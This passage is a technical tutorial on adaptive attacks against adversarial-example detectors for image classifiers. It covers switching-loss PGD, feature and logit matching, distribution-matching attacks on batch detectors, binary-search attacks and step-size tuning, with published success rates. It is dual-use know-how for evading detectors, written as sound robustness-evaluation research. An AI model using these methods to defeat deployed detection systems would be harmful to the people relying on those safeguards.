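Every attack was targeted, with a wrong class chosen at random. These are the figures from the 2021 preprint:

| Defense | Budget | Original evaluation | Selective, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
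| Honeypot | 0.01 | 2% | 99.8% | 50.5% | 100% | 93% |
| Honeypot | 0.031 | – | 99.6% | 62.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.01 | at most 13% | 83% | 44.1% | 37.4% | 16.3% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.031 | – | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.01 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 49.1% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.031 | – | 100% | 88.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
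| SPAM | 0.01 | 3% | – | – | 98.8% | 54% |
| SPAM | 0.031 | 3% | – | – | 100% | 62% |

At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a false positive rate of 5%, selective and orthogonal PGD both succeed at or near 100% of the time against all four detectors, so this setting doesn't show which method is stronger. Their results differ at the smaller budget and the stricter threshold, but neither method is better in every case. Orthogonal PGD is well ahead on the honeypot and Sensitivity Inconsistency detectors at SR@50. On Dense Layer Analysis at a budget of 0.01, selective PGD succeeds 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD only 37.4%. An evaluator who tried only orthogonal PGD there would have concluded that the detector stops over 60% of attacks.

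The preprint doesn't explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that when a detector takes the classifier's internal values as input, its gradient is nearly parallel to the classifier's, in the same or the opposite direction, so the projection removes most of the step.

An SR@50 of 93% means that most attacked images look less suspicious than a typical clean one. The SPAM attack did not achieve this. Bryniarski and colleagues found it difficult to push the detector's score below its value for the original image, and the AUC stayed at almost exactly 0.5. The attacked images therefore looked about as suspicious as clean ones, which is enough to evade detection at any usable threshold.

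Some of the honeypot figures are inconsistent. The preprint's text gives a success rate above 99.9% at a false positive rate of 50%, while its table gives 92% or 93%. The SR@50 for orthogonal PGD also falls slightly when the budget grows. Every image within 0.01 of the original is also within 0.031 of it, so a perfect search could not do worse with the larger budget. The drop is only one point, but it shows that these rates are not the highest possible.

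The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from switching. Its comparison column gives the results of the defenses' original evaluations, some of which used only existing attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues did not report results for a weighted sum with a well-tuned $\lambda$ on the same images and with the same amount of computation. Their results show that these detectors fail, but not that a weighted sum would have missed those failures. Earlier results are mixed. Carlini's weighted sum defeated a version of the honeypot defense, but a weighted sum was weaker than an alternating attack against the sentiment-analysis detector.

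A fair comparison would count every run in the search for $\lambda$. Trying eight values of $\lambda$ at 100 steps each takes 800 steps per image, so the switching attack should also get 800 steps, either in one run or as eight restarts of 100. The comparison should also account for the computation in each step, since orthogonal PGD and the weighted sum need the gradients of both losses and selective PGD needs only one.

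### Choosing between them, and oscillation at the switch

For most detectors, the fixed-target loss with a small $\kappa$ is a sensible first choice. It has no $\lambda$ to tune, takes little compute per step, and its failures are easy to diagnose by logging the margin and the detector's score. Fixing the target matters even more if the detector's rule depends on the predicted class, as in asymmetrical adversarial training.

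The angle $\theta$ between the gradients is useful for deciding whether to add the projection. Its cosine is $a \cdot b$ divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, and in the example it was −0.71. A projected step with the raw gradient keeps a fraction $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of the original progress, or half in the example.

When the cosine is clearly negative, the losses conflict, and projection keeps a step on one loss from undoing earlier progress on the other. When it is positive, a single step can lower both losses, but projection removes the part that would lower the other loss. With $b = (2, -1)$ instead of $(-2, 1)$, the projected gradient is still $(1, 2)$, but the plain step $-\alpha a$ would have lowered the classifier's loss by $10\alpha$ and the detector's by $5\alpha$. An evaluator could therefore project only when $a \cdot b$ is negative. When the cosine is close to −1,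 the projected step makes little progress. At −0.99, it lowers the classifier's loss by only about 2% as much as the plain step would.

The angle changes during an attack and between images, so the safest course is to run both methods and count an image as broken if either succeeds. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, because it is not the only way to avoid perturbation waste and may not suit a future defense.

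All switching attacks can oscillate. A step on the detector loses the target label, then a step on the classifier regains it but triggers the detector again. Sign steps can make this cycle exact. Let $a = (3, 1)$ again, but now with $b = (-1, -2)$. The signs are opposite at both pixels, so selective PGD moves by $-\alpha(1, 1)$ for the classifier and by $+\alpha(1, 1)$ for the detector. If the label flips at each step, the attack returns to the same image every two steps. A smaller $\alpha$ only makes the cycle smaller. Orthogonal PGD avoids this cycle. Its projected gradient is $(2, -1)$, with signs $(1, -1)$. Taking signs means the step is no longer orthogonal to $b$, but a step against those signs still lowers the classifier's loss by $2\alpha$ and the detector's by $\alpha$.

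With a larger $\kappa$, the attack still oscillates, but around a margin of $\kappa$ instead of the boundary between classes. To first order, a single $\ell_\infty$ step of size $\alpha$ can lower the margin by at most $\alpha$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the margin's gradient. If that norm is 40 and the step size is 2/255, the largest drop is about 0.31. With $\kappa$ a little above this, the image keeps the target label after every detector step, so any image along the way that passes the detector is a successful attack. The detector may still reject the final image after accepting an earlier one, so the code has to test the image from every step.

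Cycles also occur in ordinary PGD on a single loss. Doldo (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, detects them and stops the attack early, which saves much computation and gives exactly the same estimate of robustness. The same check is useful for a switching attack. If the step size is fixed and there is no randomness, the attack repeats itself once an image recurs, so the remaining steps are better used on a different $\kappa$, a new starting point or the other update rule.

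## Changing the goal: imitating clean inputs

Weighted sums and switching losses both include the detector's score in the attack's loss, which works badly when the score has a poor gradient or when the detector combines several tests with conflicting gradients. The attack can instead leave the score out and change the image until the network's internal values resemble those of a clean image from another class. The classifier computes its answer from those values, so it gives the wrong class. A detector that computes its score from the same values gives the altered image roughly the same score as the clean image, which it normally accepts.

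### Feature matching

Sabour and colleagues introduced this attack, usually called feature matching or a feature adversary. Write $\phi_k(x)$ for the values, or features, that the network computes at layer $k$, and $x_g$ for the clean image to imitate, called the guide. The loss, as given in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is the squared distance between the two sets of features:

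$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert \phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the attack needs a guide and a layer but no target label, because the guide's class is the target. The original version used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). PGD also works, with the attack's loss in place of cross-entropy.

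If the features matched exactly, every later computation would give the same result for $x'$ as for the guide, but in practice they match only approximately. Suppose the attack matches logits, and the guide's logit for its own class exceeds every other logit by at least $m$. An error of length $e$ in the logits can reduce this margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,e$, so the classifier gives $x'$ the guide's label whenever the loss $e^2$ is below $m^2/2$. With a margin of 6, any loss below 18 is enough. A detector may need a closer match, depending on how steeply its score changes and how far the guide's score is from the detection threshold.

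Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not keep falling as the attacked image's logit grows. If the guide's top logit is 7, raising the attacked image's logit from 7 to 20 increases the loss, so the attack doesn't produce the extreme confidence that makes baseline PGD detectable. There is also no $\lambda$ to tune.

The attack should match a layer at or before the earliest layer the detector uses. If the detector uses only the logits, matching the logits is enough. If it uses the last hidden layer, the attack should match that layer, and the logits will then match too. Matching an earlier layer covers more possible statistics but is harder. On CIFAR-10 the logits are ten numbers, while an image has 3,072 pixel values to adjust. An early layer can have more values than the image has pixel values, and then an exact match is usually impossible for any image except the guide. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues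 (2022) add in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that early layers are less sensitive to perturbations, so a small perturbation budget changes their features less.

The guide must be an image that the classifier gets right and the detector accepts, preferably by a wide margin. A randomly chosen guide may not meet these conditions or may be too far from the image under attack. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) picks the image from another class whose first-layer features are closest to those of the attacked image. An evaluator can also try several guides per image and keep any attack that succeeds, though this takes one attack per guide. The method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) accepts any feature vector as a target, even one that doesn't come from an image. But the average of many images' features may not resemble those of any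 one image, so a real guide is safer.

### "The Odds are Odd": matching the logits

"The Odds are Odd", a detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits respond. Let $y$ be the class that the classifier predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big] + \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) = s_1 + s_2$$

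and rejects the image if this exceeds a threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for any $i$. Tramèr and colleagues found their attack by looking at the two parts separately. The first, $s_1$, is large when noise often changes the prediction, and the second, $s_2$, is large when the classifier is very confident. Their sum is the part of the predicted class's lead that noise removes on average.

Some invented numbers show why the usual attacks fail. Suppose the threshold is 2.

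| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Mean lead with noise ($-s_1$) | $s_1 + s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Minimum-distortion attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Logit matching | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The detector catches minimum-distortion attacks through a large $s_1$ and baseline PGD through a large $s_2$, the two signs described in the first section. Roth and colleagues tested PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise, but its success rate stayed low. The averaging lowers $s_1$, but optimizing the loss still increases confidence without limit. If noise removes a fifth of any lead, a lead of 30 loses 6 no matter how well the attack averages over the noise.

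The attack therefore has to produce an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues chose one clean image $x_t$ for each class and used PGD to minimize $\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, for which the original paper claimed a 71.4% detection rate. This logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images using a single source of noise.

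A stronger version of the detector uses ten sources, both Gaussian and uniform, and needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image. It caught only 10%. Every extra test is another chance to reject a clean image, so each must become more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. (Tramèr and colleagues write that the thresholds have to be lower, but since the detector rejects values above the threshold, more lenient means higher.)

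Some images remained detectable because matching the logits fixes only $s_2$. The response to noise depends on the logits at nearby points, which can differ between two images with identical logits. The final attack applied EOT to the matching loss as well. The averaged loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta \lVert z(x'+\delta) - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}_\delta[z(x'+\delta)] - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert z(x'+\delta) - \mathbb{E}_\delta[z(x'+\delta)]\rVert_2^2$$

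The first part keeps the average noisy logits close to those of the guide, and the second keeps them from varying much. With this loss, the attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images, fewer than it would reject among clean images. The defense's developers had also tried EOT, but it failed because they averaged a loss that was wrong for this detector.

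### A generative classifier with four score terms

The next defense, by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, is much more complicated. For each class $k$, an encoder turns the image into a probability distribution over latent vectors, short lists of numbers meant to summarize the image. The defense draws ten of these vectors. One decoder reconstructs the image from each vector $\eta$ and another predicts its label. Each draw gets the score

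$$\text{score} = -L_{\text{recons}} - L_{\text{CE}} + \log p(\eta) - \log q(\eta \mid x, k)$$

where $L_{\text{recons}}$ is the reconstruction error, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of the decoded label for class $k$, and the last two terms compare the vector's probability before and after seeing the image. The defense combines the ten scores into a logit for class $k$. It rejects the image if the resulting class probabilities differ too much from the average for clean training images of the predicted class, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

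The original attacks optimized over all of this and failed, even with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, which is enough to turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues tried more PGD steps and more random draws, which didn't help either. They then tried plain random perturbations with thousands of restarts, and MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because the scores vary so much from draw to draw that the model misclassifies even an unaltered test image about 5% to 10% of the time, not because the model is sensitive to the perturbations. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same clean image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one error. Drawing more latent vectors would fix this but make the defense slower. An evaluator who counts a single error as a success is partly measuring this random variation.

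To find images that fool the model reliably, Tramèr and colleagues compared each of the four terms for the true class with the same term for the other classes. Only $L_{\text{CE}}$ differed much. A term that is nearly the same for every class barely affects which class the classifier picks, so the attack can leave it out. They ran PGD on $L_{\text{CE}}$ alone, averaging over 100 latent vectors, and tested the images on the defense with its usual ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

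Tramèr and colleagues dealt with the rest by imitation, matching the decoded label logits to those of a clean image from another class. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded against the classifier and detector together 99% of the time. The more obvious approach, adding the KL divergence to the attack and minimizing it directly, took a lot of computation and didn't work.

They then noticed a simpler attack. The CIFAR-10 version takes as input features from an intermediate layer of VGG, an ordinary image network, rather than pixels. Everything random or complicated comes after that layer. Matching the VGG features to those of a clean image from another class succeeded 100% of the time, without using the encoder, the decoders or the detector.

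The MNIST model has no such layer, and each adversarial image succeeded against it with 90% probability over the model's random draws. The model also fails on clean images about 10% of the time, so its randomness, rather than a weak attack, could explain the failures. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by fixing the random seed, which didn't change the model's accuracy. PGD on $L_{\text{CE}}$, stopped as soon as the image also passed the detector, then succeeded every time. The earlier failures were therefore not evidence of robustness, and with the seed fixed, the attack didn't need to imitate clean inputs.

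### A binary search between two images

The detector known as "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", whose PGD code lacked the sign operation, makes two demands that seem to conflict. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, start from the observation that a clean image usually keeps its label under random noise, yet a gradient attack can change the label in a few steps. The detector therefore rejects an image if either test fails:

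- The noise test compares the class probabilities with and without Gaussian noise, and fails if they change too much.
- The boundary test is the step count described earlier, and fails if the count is too high.

Yu and colleagues' own adaptive attack already imitated clean inputs to some extent. It took the clean image's probabilities, swapped those of the true and target classes, and aimed for the result rather than for a probability of 100% on the target class. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images for up to 400 steps. After about 100 steps, the images began to look as stable under noise as real ones, but they also began to move too far from the boundary. Yu and colleagues concluded that the attacker faces a fundamental trade-off, and claimed a worst-case detection rate of 49% at a false positive rate of 20%.

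A trade-off doesn't mean that no image passes both tests, since clean images do so routinely. It means that the attack has to stop at the right depth. Tramèr and colleagues looked for that depth directly. They generated a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ with 100 steps of standard PGD and searched the straight line between it and the clean image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

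Every point on the line is within the budget because the permitted images form a convex set. An initial search over 1,000 values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image, since the boundary test runs PGD for each value. It also sometimes missed a solution because the right $\alpha$ was below $10^{-4}$. A binary search reaches that scale in 14 halvings.

As $\alpha$ is defined, a smaller value moves the image toward the clean one, and so back toward the boundary. If the image passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, $\alpha$ must go down, by lowering the upper end of the search range. If the image is close to the boundary but fails the noise test, $\alpha$ must go up. The paper prints the opposite in both cases. Its rule would be right if $\alpha$ weighted the clean image, so the error may be only in the notation, but anyone reusing the attack should check the direction in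 the released code.

The rule as printed also declares success whenever both tests pass. The clean image itself passes both, so the search has to check the label first:

| Result at the midpoint $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ | Update |
|---|---|
| Classifier is still right | $\alpha_{\text{low}} = \alpha_{\text{mid}}$ |
| Classifier is wrong, fails only the noise test | $\alpha_{\text{low}} = \alpha_{\text{mid}}$ |
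| Classifier is wrong, fails only the boundary test | $\alpha_{\text{high}} = \alpha_{\text{mid}}$ |
| Classifier is wrong, passes both tests | success |
| Classifier is wrong, fails both tests | start again with a new $x'$ |

Suppose the label changes at $\alpha = 0.40$, the image passes the noise test from 0.55 upward, and it passes the boundary test up to 0.62. The search tries 0.5 (too shallow), 0.75 (too deep), 0.625 (slightly too deep) and 0.5625, which succeeds. The printed rule would go from 0.5 to 0.25, where the classifier is still correct, and could never reach the range that works.

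The search uses no gradient of the detector, so it avoids both the four-term loss and the BPDA approximation of the original attack. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attacks detected in either case. Because each test has a plain meaning, an attacker can also tell from a failure what to change. The method depends on the line crossing a region where both tests pass. This isn't guaranteed for a given $x'$, so the search sometimes has to start again. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that feature matching might also defeat this detector but leave that as an exercise.

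### Matching a whole set of images

Feature matching is weak against detectors that inspect a batch of images and decide whether the whole batch is clean or adversarial. Each attacked image may resemble its guide closely enough to pass alone, but the batch may still differ from a clean one in a consistent way.

Kaya and colleagues designed the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) for this case. It perturbs a batch $X_0$ together, so that its features have the same distribution as those of a set of clean guides $X_g$. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For attacked images $a$ and guides $g$ it is, in its standard squared form,

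$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,g)], \qquad k(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for images with similar features at layer $i$ and close to 0 for very different ones. Minimizing this moves the attacked images closer to the guides, while the first term stops them from crowding together. The full objective adds up the discrepancy over all $N$ layers and includes the classifier's loss for each image's target class $t_j$:

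$$\min_{\Delta} \; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_j L(x_j+\Delta_j,\, t_j)$$

Kaya and colleagues ran 200 PGD steps on batches of 250 images, with a budget of 0.03 and guides from the target classes. The weight $\gamma$ has to be tuned, as in other weighted sums, because raising it helps the attack evade the detector but makes it fool the classifier less often. On a CIFAR-10 network, $\gamma = 1$ gave a 100% success rate against the classifier, but SAMMD, a batch detector that uses the last hidden layer, caught 20% of batches of 300 images. The two rates were 97% and 6% with $\gamma = 32$, and 58% and 0.3% with $\gamma = 128$. SAMMD caught every batch of ordinary PGD images, even with only 30 images per batch.

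The sum over layers was essential. When the attack matched only the fifth layer, a detector at that layer caught 3% of batches, but one at the fourteenth caught all of them. Single-guide feature matching did worse. Whether it matched one layer or all of them, a detector at some layer caught every batch of 100, although matching layer 14 or 17 reduced detection at that layer to 0%.

A guide close to an image at one layer may be far from it at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked horse images by their distance from a given ship image at different layers. The correlation was 0.77 between the rankings at layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 between those at layers 2 and 14. SIA avoids this problem because it isn't tied to one guide. In one example, a candle image altered to be classified as a bow tie was closest to an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17.

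Matching the distribution also worked against a test that SIA had not optimized for. A detector that trains a new classifier to separate the two batches caught at most 6% of attacked batches. But SAMMD's detection rate rose to 78% when the defender had 2,000 attacked images, half of them used for tuning. Few defenders will have a batch that large and know that it is either all clean or all adversarial.

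Kaya and colleagues then ran the same images, unchanged, past four detectors that work on one image at a time. The density detector is by Feinman and colleagues. I-Defender models the last hidden layer's features for each class. JTLA, by Raghuram and colleagues, compares an image with its nearest clean neighbors at several layers. The table gives the false positive rate needed to catch 95% of attacks and a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates below 20%. Random guessing scores 95% and 0.5.

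| Detector | False positive rate, PGD | False positive rate, SIA | Partial AUC, PGD | Partial AUC, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| The Odds are Odd | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Kaya and colleagues describe the results as near chance level, which is fair for the density detector but overstates SIA's success against the others. If they standardized the partial AUC in the usual way, 0.65 means that "The Odds are Odd" still caught about 37% of SIA's attacks, averaged over false positive rates up to 20%, where guessing would catch 10%. The corresponding figure for PGD was about 48%, so SIA was only a modest improvement. The same detector caught none of the attacks that used logit matching with EOT. The experiments differ in their networks and settings, but the gap is large enough to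 suggest that a generic attack like SIA is a good first test but a poor substitute for an attack built around one detector's statistic.

### When imitation fails

Imitating a guide's features gives no protection against a detector that relies on something else. The SPAM detector, for example, counts differences between neighboring pixels. An image can match the guide's features at every late layer of the classifier and still have pixel statistics unlike those of any photograph. The attack can also match the detector's own statistics, provided they have a usable gradient. For pixel statistics, the original image is a better target than the guide because it is clean, it normally passes the detector, and the attack starts with a perfect match. The attacker must then choose how to weight the feature distance against the statistics distance, which makes the attack less simple.

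The budget may also be too small to reach the guide's features. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, which proposes a defense that compares an image's features with those of training images, feature matching succeeded on only 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it succeeded on 70.0% at a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The paper reports that the successful attacks altered some of the images' visible content. It used one guide per image, so other guides might have done better.

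Low success with feature matching is weak evidence of robustness, because the loss penalizes every difference from one particular image, while a detector may accept a wide range of features. If the feature distance stops falling while the image is still correctly classified or rejected, the evaluator can try a closer guide or a later layer, or use the partly matched image as the starting point for a switching loss, which only requires the image to pass the threshold.

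Adversarial training makes imitation harder too, since it trains the network to respond less to small changes. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SIA's success rate at a budget of 0.03 was 42%, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Increasing the budget to 0.07 raised the success rate to 82% and the detection rate to 46%.

Finally, imitation depends on white-box access, because the features to match belong to one particular network. Kaya and colleagues built SIA images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another with the same architecture but different weights. The success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and the best single-layer detector caught 84% of batches of 100, compared with 3% when the attacker had the right weights.

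## Running the attack longer and searching more widely

An attack with good gradients and a sound loss function can still fail because it stops too early or searches too narrowly. Running it "longer" can mean any of six changes, each of which fixes a different failure.

| Change | Failure it repairs | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Different step size | The attack can't cross the budget in the steps it has, or it jumps over the successful images | None |
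| More random draws per step | Noise from a randomized defense drowns out the gradient | In proportion to the draws |
| More steps | The loss is still improving when the attack stops | In proportion to the steps |
| More target classes | The attack heads for a wrong class that the detector rejects | In proportion to the classes |
| More restarts | The run ends at a poor local optimum | In proportion to the restarts |
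| Different optimizer | Runs from every starting point fail on the same images | Varies, plus new code |

This is also a sensible order in which to try them. A better step size takes no extra computation, and a noisy gradient undermines every later change. Adding steps comes before adding restarts because if a run stopped too early, restarts of the same length will mostly fail for the same reason.

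### A defense that fell to a longer search

Ensemble Diversity is a classifier defense without a detector, so an attack on it only has to produce a wrong label. It trains several networks to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes and combines their outputs, in the hope that one perturbation won't fool them all. Nothing in this training seems to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues kept standard PGD and changed only the search. They attacked the CIFAR-10 version at a budget of 0.01:

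| Attack | Steps on an image that survives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 10 | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 10 | 26% |
| 50 steps | 50 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 250 | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 750 | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | about 800 | 5% |
| That attack repeated | under 1,000 | 0% |

The largest improvement came from tripling the step size, which requires no extra computation. Ten steps of ε/10 cover a total distance of ε, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of its range only if all ten steps go the same way. From a random start, about half the pixels are more than ε away from any given edge and can't reach it. This may explain why, in the original results, an attack that differs from PGD only in starting from the clean image tended to do better than PGD. With the larger steps, a pixel can cross its whole range and still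 turn back.

Running PGD for more than 250 steps left accuracy at 10%, so the attack had converged. But the remaining images weren't robust, since an attack with more starting points and a different optimizer found adversarial examples for all of them. A plateau shows that one kind of search has stopped finding adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that none exist.

### Searching from the other side

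The attack that finished the job comes from Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. PGD starts near the clean image and moves outward. This attack starts from an image that is already misclassified but too far away, uses a binary search to find the boundary between success and failure, and follows that boundary toward the clean image. Write $a(x') = 0$ for the boundary, with $a$ negative where the attack succeeds. From the current image $x_k$, each step $\delta$ solves

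$$\min_\delta \lVert x - x_k - \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(x_k) + \nabla a(x_k)^\top \delta = 0, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \le r$$

and keeps the pixels in their valid range. The first condition keeps the image on the boundary, as far as a straight-line approximation can. (The paper prints it with the opposite sign on $a$.) The second limits the step to a region where that approximation is reasonable. Against Ensemble Diversity, Tramèr and colleagues took their starting images from 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the real one.

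The benefit of changing the optimizer is hard to predict. Brendel and colleagues tuned every attack they compared. On Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network, their attack reduced accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for PGD. On his CIFAR-10 network, their attack reduced accuracy to 57.0% and PGD reduced it to 57.1%.

Their six test models include no detector, but the method accepts any boundary with a usable gradient. For a targeted attack on a classifier and detector together, an evaluator could use

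$$a(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\;\; g(x') - \phi\Big)$$

and start from a clean image of class $t$ that the detector accepts. The boundary is the same whatever the scale of the two terms, so no $\lambda$ is needed to define it. The attack may still zigzag where both conditions are only just met, because the gradient there describes only one of them.

### Compute or loss design?

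By contrast, extra search barely helped against the detector based on asymmetrical adversarial training. Repairing the loss had already cut the integrated classifier's accuracy by 19 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues then increased the steps from 100 to 200 and the restarts to 10, which lowered accuracy by only about one more point. This took 20 times the compute if they applied both increases to every target class.

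The attack on Ensemble Diversity used a suitable loss but stopped very early in its search. A longer search would have added little to the attack on the asymmetrical detector, whose loss rewarded the wrong thing. An evaluator can usually use a log of the run to distinguish these cases. If the loss keeps improving but the number of successes doesn't rise, the loss needs to be changed. If the loss is still improving at the last step and successes are rising with it, the attack needs more steps. If the final loss varies widely between restarts, more restarts are likely to help.

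The one-point gain is also weaker evidence of the detector's robustness than it looks, because Tramèr and colleagues report only extending the same PGD search. On Ensemble Diversity, PGD also levelled off, but a different optimizer then eliminated the remaining 7% accuracy. They give other reasons to trust their estimate, including that the defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking.

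Running more steps doesn't help when the gradient is bad. On the k-winners-take-all defense, Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The attack that later broke the defense took only 100 steps, but it averaged many gradient evaluations at each step, for a total of two million per image.

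### Why the step size matters

The one-dimensional example from earlier shows how an attack can run forever without succeeding. The classifier is wrong from $\delta = 0.5$ upward, and the detector flags the input from 0.8. A switching attack that starts at 0 with a step of 0.4 goes first to 0.4, where the classifier is still right, and then to 0.8, where the detector flags the input. It then steps back to 0.4 and keeps alternating between those two points. With a step of 0.2, it succeeds on the third step, at 0.6, where the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the input.

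A random start can also break the cycle. With a step of 0.4, a quarter of the starting points between −1 and 1 lead to such a cycle and the rest succeed, so five random starts would all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts. Very small steps fail because the run ends too early. With a step of 0.01, the attack needs 50 steps to get from 0 to 0.5, so a 20-step run ends at 0.2.

The same trade-off appears in *RAID*, a 2025 benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images that is unrelated to the 2020 detector of that name. Its attack ran for 10 steps at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The relative fall in AUC was 64.8% with a step size of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03, and 40.1% with 0.05, which is larger than the budget itself. At a budget of 16/255, 0.03 was the best of the three step sizes.

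The best steps there were between a third and a half of the budget, and the tripled step against Ensemble Diversity was 0.3 of the budget. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 models, and $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum was most often the best fixed setting. A quarter of the budget is therefore a reasonable first step size to try, followed by values three or four times smaller and larger.

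### Schedules, momentum and APGD

A step-size schedule removes the need to choose a single step size. Large steps early on let the attack explore the whole budget, and small steps later let it settle on a good point. Many schedules shrink the step at fixed times, but Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) shrinks it when progress stalls. Its only free setting is the number of steps.

APGD also adds momentum, which carries part of the last movement into the next one. For an objective $f$ that the attack raises, the $\ell_\infty$ update is

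$$u_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + 0.75\,(u_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current step size. In the one-dimensional example, the momentum term is enough to break the cycle. After moving from 0.4 to 0.8, the attack takes three quarters of a step back (−0.3), adds a quarter of its last movement (+0.1), and lands on 0.6.

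The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of each pixel's range. APGD reviews it at checkpoints that become more frequent as the run goes on. With 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best value found hasn't improved since.

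After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far and searches around it. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is $\varepsilon/128$.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. The 1,000-step run explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. In Croce and Hein's tests, by contrast, fixed-step PGD soon levelled off whatever its step size. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

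APGD's average advantage is modest. On the same 43 models, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. With cross-entropy, average accuracy under attack was 54.00% for APGD and 54.84% for the most reliable PGD variant. Switching that variant to the margin loss lowered accuracy to 50.42%, so changing the loss had about five times the effect of changing the schedule. APGD's main attraction is that it needs no tuning. APGD did worse than PGD mostly on models with masked gradients, where the extreme step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

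### What to change for a detector

Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack, the package of four attacks that includes APGD, can't be applied directly to defenses that detect adversarial examples. APGD's update works with any loss, but the algorithm's bookkeeping needs to change.

APGD uses the objective's value to decide whether a step helped, which image is the best so far and when to halve the step size. With a switching loss, it could therefore save an image that the classifier still labels correctly as the best one, and return to it each time it halves the step size. Subtracting a large constant from the loss used before the switch, as described earlier, prevents this. With that change, an attack that keeps losing and regaining the target label improves on only about half its steps, which is below the required 75%. APGD then halves the step size, which usually helps when an attack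 is oscillating.

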